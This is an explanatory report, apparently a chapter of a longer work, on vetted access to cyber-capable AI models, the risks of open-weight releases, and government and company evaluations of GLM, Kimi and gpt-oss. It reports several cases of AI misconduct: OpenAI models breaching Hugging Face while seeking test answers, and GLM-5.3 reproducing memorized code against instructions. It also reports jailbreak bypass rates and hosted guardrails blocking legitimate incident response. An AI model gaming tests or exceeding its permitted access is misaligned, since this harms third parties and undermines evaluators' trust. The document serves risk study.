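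The arrangement continues with the current versions, and most users lose little by it. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervene. The Peruvian group, which has no use for cyberattack capabilities, would hardly notice the difference. People in security work are more likely to notice it. Anthropic acknowledged that many users had found Fable 5's safeguards too broad.

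Both versions became unavailable soon after launch. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off. It understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

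On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, reportedly around 100 of them (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5, which had been unavailable for 19 days, returned the next day.

Customers lost access to the models even though they had broken no rules. Weights stored on their own machines would have kept working, even if the government had banned their use. Partners outside the United States have more reason to worry, since the first organisations to regain access to Mythos were American.

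### Who can get vetted access now

Anthropic has since opened Mythos to more security workers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, sets out three tiers.

| Tier | Who may apply | Work it permits | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | No default limit | Two days |
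| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks, including writing the code for them | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Individuals have to show a passport or other official photo ID, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. Testers who work alone cannot apply for Red Team Access. A testing firm needs a recognised accreditation or similar proof. A smaller firm without one must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and supply a recent report, contract or client reference.

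Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems. A firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate permission for each service, and Anthropic does not yet approve products that let customers prompt the model themselves. Anthropic normally keeps users' data to look for misuse. It can narrow or withdraw access at its own discretion if it sees policy violations.

Independent researchers, volunteer maintainers and bug bounty hunters can now apply for access, whereas Glasswing was for selected organisations. Anthropic runs a similar programme for life scientists. The eligibility rules show who may apply but not how many applicants are accepted, so they are weak evidence of how many people these programmes reach.

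OpenAI has a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which checks users' identity and gives verified defenders fuller help with security work while still restricting more dangerous requests. In August 2026 OpenAI added "Blue" and "Red" tiers to Daybreak, its wider security programme, along with a model for approved users, as TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported. It launched a stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber, in November. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, wrote that only a small number of approved customers would have it at first. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page offers defenders $1 billion in credits, which could help security teams that qualify for a model but cannot afford it.

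Companies can also let people benefit from a restricted model without giving them direct access. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) described security products that run Mythos in the background. A customer submits code and receives a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but cannot ask the model to write an attack. Such products could reach far more organisations than vetting can, but they give users the least freedom because the product's maker has already decided what they may ask for.

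### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an automated attacker broke into part of Hugging Face's systems over a weekend and stole several credentials. OpenAI later said its own models had caused the breach (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). The models had been looking for answers to tests OpenAI's staff were giving them (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026).

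Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company investigated an attack. The company wanted AI models to work out what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. It first sent the log to leading hosted models, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face wrote that the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

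Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the days Hugging Face would normally have expected. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log in-house, which would have been a good reason to use a local model even if the hosted models had carried out the request.

The case shows that defenders need to have their access approved before an attack begins. A company cannot wait two weeks for a review during a break-in, and even two days is a long time. Hugging Face hosts millions of models and is clearly a legitimate business, but that did not help while the guardrails were evaluating the text of its requests. Defenders without approval could only use a model that did not require it.

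This is still only one case, and Hugging Face did not name the hosted models or say whether it had applied for trusted access to them. Vetted access might have worked if the company had arranged it in advance. Hugging Face also has engineers and hardware that a hospital or a town council would lack, so they would get less use from a large open-weight model in an emergency. The company said the episode was not a reason to oppose safeguards on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines. Defenders can follow that advice only if developers keep publishing such models, and Z.ai delayed the release of the next version, GLM-5.3.

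### Weights for approved recipients

A developer that offers a gated download has to trust every recipient not to share the files, as Meta found with the first LLaMA. When Meta announced the model in February 2023, it invited researchers to apply for the weights and considered each application. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Anyone willing to ignore Meta's terms could then get the weights without its approval.

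Universities and companies that wanted to work openly still needed Meta's approval for access to earlier Llama models. Later models were much easier to get, but a developer at the Chinese company Ant Group said he could not apply for a Llama licence because his identity documents placed him in mainland China.

Limited sharing before a release can give outsiders some influence over the finished model. Hugging Face gave start-ups an unfinished version of SmolLM, its family of small models, to test and used their comments during the last stages of training. AI Singapore, a national research programme, had early access to Meta's Llama models and talked to Meta's staff in private channels. It worked more closely with Google, and together they built the fourth version of SEA-LION, a model for Southeast Asian languages. These outsiders had more say over design than any Glasswing partner, but they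 were few and already well connected.

### Fourteen open projects

Those two examples come from Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, who interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects. They took the 250 most downloaded models on Hugging Face whose base models people had adapted more than 100 times, then picked active projects of different kinds whose developers were willing to talk. This selection included no volunteer-led projects, so the researchers added other projects they knew of, which supplied 11 of the 17 interviewees. The interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes. One researcher sorted each transcript by theme and a second checked the work.

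The method is good for learning how collaboration works but not for estimating how common it is, because Linåker and colleagues chose well-known projects that had survived. They also spoke to developers, not to the volunteers who may have felt ignored. One of the researchers works for Hugging Face, which ran or coordinated two of the projects.

Most outsiders join after a model is finished, when they can adapt it, test it and report problems. Few take part in pretraining, and fewer still in the fine-tuning before a release. An interviewee from Ai2 said that companies guard their training methods closely, so informal chats are easy to arrange but formal collaboration is not. A lack of skills is another barrier. SpeakLeash, a Polish foundation, has about 100 active community members, but a small internal team does most of the model training because few people in Poland know how to do it.

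Some work is also much easier to divide among contributors. A Quechua speaker can translate 50 test questions without knowing what anyone else is doing, but someone who wants to change the model's vocabulary has to persuade everyone whose work depends on it, and do so before training starts. SpeakLeash's community gave more than 60,000 responses to surveys on offensive language. Aya, a project of the Canadian company Cohere's non-profit arm, drew more than 3,000 contributors to collect data in 101 languages. Its organisers often held the same meeting four times for different time zones.

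According to the interviewee from Aya, speakers of neglected languages were especially keen to help because they knew other models had left them out. Others joined to learn skills, publish research or find better jobs. Institutions had their own reasons. The team behind the German project OpenGPT-X used 800,000 hours of publicly funded computing and felt it owed taxpayers something in return. Developers in Thailand thought they could not compete with OpenAI alone and hoped that sharing would help the whole country catch up. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence found that openness attracted people who might otherwise have gone to companies.

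Linåker and colleagues found five ways of running a project.

| Who runs it | Examples | Who makes the main decisions | What outsiders mostly do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Llama, SmolLM | The company's staff | Adapt the finished model and send comments |
| One research institute | Olmo, SEA-LION | The institute, subject to agreements with partners and funders | Contribute under contract, or adapt the finished model |
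| Several institutions | OpenGPT-X | The ten partners, under a grant agreement | Join as a partner with a fixed task |
| Volunteers backed by a non-profit | Pythia, Bielik | A core team | Collect data, rate answers and run projects of their own |
| Volunteers backed by a company | BLOOM | Working groups, with the company holding the final say | Join a working group before training begins |

Even the volunteer projects leave some decisions to a small group, and outsiders have the most influence where a mistake would do little harm. EleutherAI lets people start their own projects on its chat server, but its staff control the software that thousands of others use to test models, because a careless change could break those users' work.

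Safety hardly came up in the interviews, apart from copyright and data licences, which Linåker and colleagues found striking. This weakens the case for joint projects, because letting more people help build a model does not ensure that any of them will test it for dangerous abilities.

### BLOOM

BigScience, the project that built BLOOM, is one of the most ambitious attempts to involve outsiders before a model exists. Hugging Face sent personal invitations to 200–300 people and then opened the project to anyone. About a thousand people from 66 countries and more than 250 organisations took part. An organiser spent a lot of time looking for people outside the team's own contacts, such as those interested in working on South America. The project also welcomed contributors with non-technical expertise.

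Participants worked on questions that outsiders almost never get to discuss. One group considered the model's basic architecture, another dealt with the hardware, and others worked on the data. The Peruvian group could have argued at this stage for a vocabulary that suits Quechua.

Power was still uneven. Between 12 and 45 Hugging Face employees worked on the project full-time. Only Hugging Face dealt with the managers of the French supercomputer used to train the model, and its chief scientific officer made the final decisions. Volunteers with day jobs could attend meetings and write code, but they could hardly have as much influence as the full-time team.

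Making decisions with so many people was also slow. An interviewee from EleutherAI considered it a poor way to run a research project, saying that "committees are very inefficient ways to reach consensus" because they tend to produce compromises. This is an outside view from an organisation that prefers a strong core team. Speed still matters, however, as BigScience set out to recreate GPT-3 and BLOOM came out two years after it.

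### Marin

Marin, a newer project that calls itself an "open lab", borrows its methods from open-source software and publishes its research from the first day. Someone who wants to change how the model is trained writes the change in code and submits it as a pull request, a public proposal to alter the shared files. Others comment on it, and it goes into the project if the reviewers accept it.

Marin's approach could suit outsiders better than BigScience's committees did. They can contribute one good idea without joining a working group or attending meetings, and everyone can see why the project rejected a proposal. Failed experiments are also public, which saves other teams from repeating them. But contributors need to write code, so the approach favours programmers over, for example, Quechua teachers. Testing an accepted idea also requires computers, and whoever provides them can decide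 which ideas to try first. Marin appeared too late for Linåker and colleagues to include it among their 14 projects, but they recommend experimenting with it.

### Influence, capability and money

Outsiders currently have the least influence over the most capable models. Mythos partners can use one of the strongest models but cannot change it, while BigScience's volunteers helped design a model that was behind the frontier when it was released. The reason is largely financial. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has little reason to let outsiders choose its architecture, and the projects that would let them cannot raise that much.

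Many joint projects save money by starting from a company's model. SpeakLeash built its Polish models on Mistral's, and AI Singapore has used both Llama and Gemma. AI Singapore found that Gemma's vocabulary suited Southeast Asian languages better, while Llama worked with more of the tools that other people use. It could choose between the two vocabularies and had some chance to discuss Gemma's next vocabulary with Google, an opportunity that a smaller group usually wouldn't have.

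Public supercomputers let some projects train models from scratch. Their operators often welcome the work because training a large model is a hard test of a new machine. France's Jean Zay centre invited BigScience, and Poland's Cyfronet centre provided computing for SpeakLeash. These arrangements usually last for one allocation, so a project may have to apply again before it can train a second model.

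Masakhane, an African language-technology community, hired a community manager because the volunteers who had done the job kept moving on to other things. Its interviewee warned against taking people's knowledge without giving anything back, and advised projects to ask contributors how they wanted to be paid or credited.

The code, techniques and data from a joint project can outlast it, however. Former BigScience participants took its code and techniques to companies including Mistral and Cohere. Masakhane's members began collecting data partly because earlier African datasets were too expensive for African universities. Once they had published their own data, no company or government could take it away from them.

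## Estimating the risk that a release adds

A company that publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw them if the model turns out to be dangerous. Before releasing them, it therefore has to estimate what strangers could do with the model for as long as copies exist.

### What a developer gives up

A host can monitor use, close accounts, improve its safeguards and withdraw the model. All of these options are permanently lost once the weights are public, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. A developer can still publish an improved version, but nobody has to install it. People who hold the weights can also remove the safeguards the developer trained into the model.

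A little oversight remains after release because many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which know what models they are running. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers could arrange some monitoring with these companies. This might catch careless users, but somebody planning a serious attack can avoid it by running a private copy.

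Because a release cannot be undone, publishing a dangerous model can do more harm than delaying a safe one. Suppose a developer does not know whether its model is dangerous and expects to find out in three months. Waiting would deprive the public of three months of use if the model is safe, whereas publishing would cause harm for years if it is dangerous. Thinking Machines Lab adds that a model held back today may become less risky as defences improve. These are reasons to delay only if the delay will produce better information or better defences. Otherwise the developer will face the same question in three months, and the public will have gone without the model in the meantime.

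### Marginal risk in six steps

Evidence that a published model could help a criminal is not enough to show that publishing it is dangerous, because the criminal may already have equally good help. Marginal risk is the difference that the release makes:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

Suppose that 100 criminal groups would use a new model to break into companies, and that 60 of them could do as much with an older open-weight model and another 25 by bypassing a hosted model's safeguards. The release then adds 15 capable groups. An analyst who left out hosted models would put the increase at 40, and one who left out all existing models would put it at 100.

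Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for this kind of analysis, adapted from methods in computer security. The table shows how they applied the steps in early 2024 to one threat, the use of AI to search software for flaws automatically.

| Step | Question | Answer in early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would misuse the model, and how? | Lone hackers, small groups or states would search for flaws to exploit |
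| 2. Existing risk | How serious is the threat without open models? | Attackers need only one flaw, and have long had automated search tools |
| 3. Existing defences | What already protects people? | Several layers of protection, the same search tools, and rewards for people who report flaws |
| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | What do open models add? | No known case of criminals succeeding with one; hosts of closed models can monitor use, but cannot easily tell an attacker's search from a defender's |
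| 5. Ease of defence | How hard would the extra risk be to counter? | Language models also improve defenders' tools, and defenders have better access to their own systems |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | What must hold for the answer to be right? | Defenders keep better tools than attackers and invest in using them; better models do not upset the balance |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. Using the same steps, they found considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because users could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, others could then use the fine-tuned models without any skill, and defences were poor.

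Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and judged six incomplete. They thought Seger and colleagues had described the threat of cyberattacks without establishing how bad it already was or giving evidence that open models made it worse. Kapoor and colleagues added that an incomplete analysis may still be correct.

Some of the 2024 answers are out of date. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that, according to AI companies' own analyses, criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in cyber operations. A company can detect such misuse on models it hosts, but nobody can monitor private copies of open models in the same way, so a shortage of recorded cases involving open models is weak evidence that they are safe. The threat has also grown from finding flaws to writing working attacks and carrying them out across a whole network.

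The assumption in the last row, that defenders have better tools, has become the most important one. It holds only while open models trail the best closed ones and defenders can use the closed ones. Governments have begun to measure the gap between open and closed models.

### How far open models trail the frontier

In July 2026 AISI published a comparison of two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models released earlier. For each open model, AISI looked for the newest closed models that performed about as well, then counted the months between their release dates.

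AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. AISI grouped them by the experience a person would need, from a technical background with little security knowledge to more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

The second was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines and a planned 32-step attack route. The model starts with access to the network and has to work out every step itself. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

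On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. On the simulated network, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI's headline estimate is therefore a gap of four to seven months, shorter than the gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

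The estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro was about five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for cyberattacks. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few such networks. A model may also stall there because it plans badly over long tasks, even if it knows enough about hacking.

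Two of AISI's choices affect how to interpret the gap. It probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it did not try hard to get the best out of them. It also matched them with closed models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps it had seen. AISI warned that it could not predict from its result whether open models would catch up with those two as quickly.

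The open models were also cheaper, at the prices their developers advertised.

| What AISI compared | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One 100-million-token run on the network | $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $46 (GLM-5.2) |
| One 100-million-token run on the network | $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
| One task that both models always solved | $15.17 (Opus 4.6) | $6.12 (GLM-5.2) |
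| One task that both models always solved | $12.50 (Opus 4.5) | $0.28 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |

The last two rows are the fairer comparison, because both models finished the same work. DeepSeek V4-Pro did it for about a forty-fifth of the price. But these prices are for using each model on its developer's own service, where the developer could see an attack being prepared. A criminal who wants secrecy has to run a private copy on suitable hardware, which may cost more.

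### The joint test of Kimi K3

Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot AI was due to publish its weights. They used the same simulated network and a benchmark called ExploitBench, which contains 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable version of the software and the fix, and has to write the most powerful attack it can. Its score is the percentage of steps it completes towards taking over the software.

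UK AISI / CAISI (2026) scored Kimi K3 at 32% and GLM-5.2 at 24%. Two weeks earlier, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, so a difference of two or three points means little. The most serious result a model could achieve was running code of its own choosing. Kimi K3 never did this, while the best closed models did it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

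In one of its ten runs, though, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps. Four publicly released closed models had done this before, the best two in six and seven runs out of ten. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 0.1 probability of success, 22 independent attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. On real systems, failed attempts may alert somebody, whereas The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI therefore limit their conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered. Many clinics, schools and town councils have networks this small and weakly defended.

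The American models were tested with their outer safeguards off to measure their full ability, but the public cannot use them that way. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks, so the gap between what a criminal can get from Kimi K3 and from a public closed model is probably smaller than the scores suggest.

CAISI found a similar weakness in GLM-5.2. The model refused most of 30 requests that openly described a malicious purpose, but never refused to write attacks for ten ExploitBench tasks, which look like ordinary security work.

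### Conflicting measurements of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and published the weights after a short delay. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had deliberately improved the model's hacking ability by training it in controlled environments to find flaws. Several organisations then compared the model with closed models.

| Who tested it | What they measured | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
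|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Finding and confirming known flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | 83.8% (Mythos 5) |
| Z.ai | Turning flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) |
| Z.ai | Attacks written in six hours | 130 | 247 (Mythos 5) |
| Anthropic | Attempts that produced a working attack | 12% | 14% (Mythos) |
| Irregular | Attack scenarios completed at least once | 3 of 13 | 9 of 10 (GPT-6 Astra) |

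Z.ai's figures come from Baptista and Chen's reporting for Reuters, and the others from AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The table leaves out the US government's test because its result was an estimate in months. AsiaOne reported that CAISI's parent agency called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and placed it about four months behind leading American systems.

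The gap varies too much between tests to give as a single figure. GLM-5.3 had caught up at finding flaws and was close in Anthropic's test of writing attacks, but it was far behind in scenarios where each stage depends on the one before. Irregular, a security research firm, had given GPT-6 Astra a slightly different set of scenarios, but that can hardly explain the difference between three out of 13 and nine out of ten. The first four rows are more relevant to the risk from criminals who already know how to move through a network, and the last row to the risk from beginners who would leave the whole attack to the model.

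*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic staff, reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it benefits when open models look dangerous. It also chose the techniques and knows its own safeguards well, so this comparison deserves more caution than the capability figures, which broadly agree with CAISI's. The percentages also matter less than they seem to, because people who have the weights can remove the safeguards. They matter most for unskilled users and anyone using a hosted copy.

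Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious actors could do, and acknowledged that defenders could benefit too. Anyone with enough hardware can check the first part of their work, because the weights are public. CAISI, for example, downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. Outside researchers need the company's cooperation to test a closed model with its safeguards off.

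Irregular also found a problem that affects many tests of this kind. It had inserted flaws into well-known open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reported that code memorized in training had contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorized the original program can spot what somebody has changed. This would not help an attacker find an undiscovered flaw, because the memorized version would contain that flaw too. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular told it not to. High scores for finding flaws can therefore exaggerate a model's ability. The problem does not necessarily make GLM-5.3 look better relative to closed models, because Irregular had seen them use memorized code too.

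### How developers test their own releases

Outside tests of an open model are most useful before release, when the developer can still decide not to release the model. In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, with an unusually detailed account of its own testing.

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI had to consider how others might modify it. The version it planned to release scored zero on one set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer, so the score did not measure its knowledge. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore simulated an attacker with technical skill, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's training system to train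 versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They did not publish these versions.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions about the release. The first is whether an adversary could bring the model up to the capability level OpenAI calls High. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. The second is whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

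Wallace and colleagues answered the first by comparing their altered versions of gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. In biology, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's internal tests and lower on the rest. It answered some written questions better than human experts but was worse than them at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In hacking, it scored below o3 on every test. On simulated networks, all the models failed completely without hints.

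Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking exercise to solve three-quarters of them. They thought a rich attacker might make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but that the number would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

On the second question, SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, found in tests that the altered gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, one of the best open models of the time. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group agreed that the model did not reach High, and the company released gpt-oss.

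The comparison with other open models was biased against gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues had not given DeepSeek R1 or the others the same adversarial training, so they underestimated what an attacker could already do with those models. They may also have underestimated what a determined attacker could do with gpt-oss, because their training data were limited and their software tools simple. The model will also remain available as methods improve beyond those they could use in 2025.

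Thinking Machines Lab followed a similar plan in 2026 for Inkling and Inkling-Small, its first open-weight language models. It ran its own tests on weapons, hacking and other harmful requests, including some in 17 languages with images and sound. It also gave four outside organisations early access. FAR.AI looked for dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking, Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage by the model itself, and Scale AI and Handshake AI covered general misuse and the treatment of vulnerable users. The company also studied how dangerous fine-tuning could make the models.

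Thinking Machines Lab concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add materially to the risk that existing open models already posed. Unlike OpenAI's paper, the company's account also treats convenience as a source of risk, because an average model can still add to the danger if it is easier to customise than its competitors or works with images that they cannot handle. The company calls a finding that a model does not advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient".

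Both companies wanted to release their models and decided how to test them. OpenAI took outside feedback on its study, and Thinking Machines Lab paid attention to outside testers. This helps, but a company that assesses its own model can still choose the comparison that suits it.

### Many small steps

Comparing a new model with existing open models is a reasonable way to judge a single release, because withholding the model protects nobody from an equally good one that anyone can already download. But each release becomes part of the comparison for the next, so a series of releases that each add little risk can eventually reach any level of danger.

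Suppose a model that scores 50 on some scale would let amateurs carry out serious attacks, and the best open model scores 30. Five developers, one after another, publish models that score 34, 38, 42, 46 and 50. Each can truthfully say that its model is only four points better than the best one already available. After the fifth release, amateurs can carry out serious attacks, though no developer decided to give them that ability. Nobody can take the earlier models back, so the baseline for judging each new release never falls.

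Something like this happened on ExploitBench in the summer of 2026. GLM-5.2 scored 24% in June, Kimi K3 32% in July and GLM-5.3 54.4% in August, by Z.ai's own measurement. Moonshot AI could have described Kimi K3's increase as modest. GLM-5.3's increase was large, but it also raised the baseline, so a developer that now publishes a model scoring 54% can say the release adds no risk.

Wallace and colleagues saw this problem a year earlier and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, since a series of releases could push open models to a dangerous level "even without any clear step change improvements". A developer following this advice would decide in advance what its model must not enable anyone to do, and keep to that limit regardless of what its competitors had published. It could also compare its model with what was available a year before, not just with last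 month's best. With that comparison, the fifth developer in the example would have to report an increase of 20 points.

Comparing capabilities is also the wrong way to estimate added risk if a model's main novelty is its low price. If DeepSeek V4-Pro had come out after GLM-5.2, comparing their scores would have shown no added risk. But a long run cost $1.19 with V4-Pro and $46 with GLM-5.2, so an attacker with $1,000 could afford about 840 runs instead of 21.

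An absolute limit works best if all the leading developers accept it, because once one company has crossed it, a second company that respects it loses users without making the public much safer. Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework cannot supply this coordination. They also say that it does not weigh risks against benefits or count what is lost when a model is not released. A developer could follow all six steps, find a small but real marginal risk, and still need to decide whether a Quechua chatbot and thousands of other projects justify it.

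### Attackers and defenders of software

The effect of a release also depends on whether attackers or defenders make better use of it. In software, both start by using a model to find flaws, which attackers then exploit and defenders fix.

The case for wide access is that there are many defenders and they can do things attackers cannot. Defenders can examine their own source code and records, and Kapoor and colleagues argue that analysing these at machine speed favours the side with better access to the system. A good fix also protects everyone who installs it. Defenders can use an open model when hosted models refuse their requests, as in the Hugging Face breach. Z.ai released OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws, according to a *WIRED* article reposted by traeai.

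A column in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, went further. It called keeping dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle" and predicted that everyone would eventually have a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desk. In that case, governments would do better to focus on securing computers than on restricting models. If the author is right, each month of restriction achieves little, and defenders without access lose a month of practice.

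The case for restriction starts with the delay between finding a flaw and fixing it. A model can find a flaw in minutes or hours, but people have to repair it, and then everyone who uses the software has to install the repair. Of the flaws disclosed through Project Glasswing by June, maintainers had fixed about 6%. A published fix can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. ExploitBench measures almost exactly this skill of using a fix to attack unpatched software, since it gives the model the fix along with the vulnerable program. As open models get better at this, installing updates late becomes more dangerous.

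Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals also stand to gain more from open models than large companies do, because large companies can already use the best closed ones. In his view, most criminal operations involve many ordinary tasks, such as breaking in, staying hidden and spreading to other machines, and don't depend on any single difficult one. A model that a gang runs privately could help with all of these tasks. A gang that used a hosted model would risk losing its account and leaving evidence with the provider.

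The two cases can both be true because they apply to different computers. A browser that updates itself can receive a fix within days, so its users probably gain if more people search it for flaws. A clinic in rural Peru with an old server and no technician gains nothing from a model that finds the server's flaws, but an attacker could use the same model against it. Thinking Machines Lab likewise writes that open models could either help defenders repair flaws first or speed up attacks on large numbers of unrepaired systems.

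The gap between closed and open models gives defenders a head start. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw and an open model can find it 120 days later. An organisation that installs the fix within 30 days is safe before the open model is available. One that takes 300 days is exposed for 180 days. A longer gap would help the second organisation, but so would helping it install fixes sooner, which would also protect it from attackers who don't use AI.

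For now, the argument for caution seems stronger for models that can write working attacks as well as the best closed ones than for models that only match what criminals can already download, because repairs are slow and the least protected systems will get them last. The argument weakens over time for all models.

### Biological attack and defence

A biological attack is harder to carry out than a software attack because it takes physical work as well as information. But defence is slower, since human bodies can't be updated the way software can.

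The best argument for open access is that a lack of information may not be what stops people from making biological weapons. An open model can give accurate facts about dangerous diseases, but so can the internet. Kapoor and colleagues cite 2024 studies by Mouton and others and by Patwardhan and others, which found that language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for an attack beyond what the internet alone provides. They suggest that controls on later stages of an attack might do more good than controls on information. gpt-oss is weak at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, which supports the argument because such practical knowledge is hard to get from books. The same models can also help people who work on diagnostics, vaccines and ordinary medicine, most of whom will never go through biosecurity vetting.

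Supporters of restriction can answer that the 2024 studies tested much weaker models. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. OpenAI had treated its closed product ChatGPT Agent as High in biology shortly before it released gpt-oss. Companies can maintain and improve such safeguards on a hosted model, but not on a published one. Defence also takes much longer in biology than in software. Even when scientists know what they are facing, people have to test, manufacture and distribute a treatment, and an outbreak can spread in the meantime. A single successful attack could therefore do harm that few cyberattacks could match.

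There is little direct evidence about open models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, but CAISI did not measure whether the answers were correct. Most of OpenAI's tests were harmless stand-ins for parts of the work. Nobody can ethically run the experiment that would answer the question, so developers have to decide whether to release a model with less evidence than they have about hacking.

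Restriction is easier to justify in biology than in software, even though its critics are right that nobody has shown how much open models add to the risk. In software, withholding a capability that attackers want also denies it to the many people who need it to repair their own systems. Far fewer people need detailed help with dangerous pathogens, and those who do usually work in institutions that can vouch for them. The Peruvian group could serve farmers and patients without such help. A developer can therefore set a lower limit on acceptable risk in biology without shutting out most of the people that open release is meant to bring in.

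## Reducing the risk while widening access

A developer that is worried about a model has options besides simply publishing or withholding it. It can widen access in steps, so that people who defend computer systems get the model before everyone else. OpenAI and Z.ai have both tried releasing a model in steps. A developer can also publish a version that lacks some dangerous knowledge, though removing knowledge is mostly still at the research stage.

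### GPT-2's nine months

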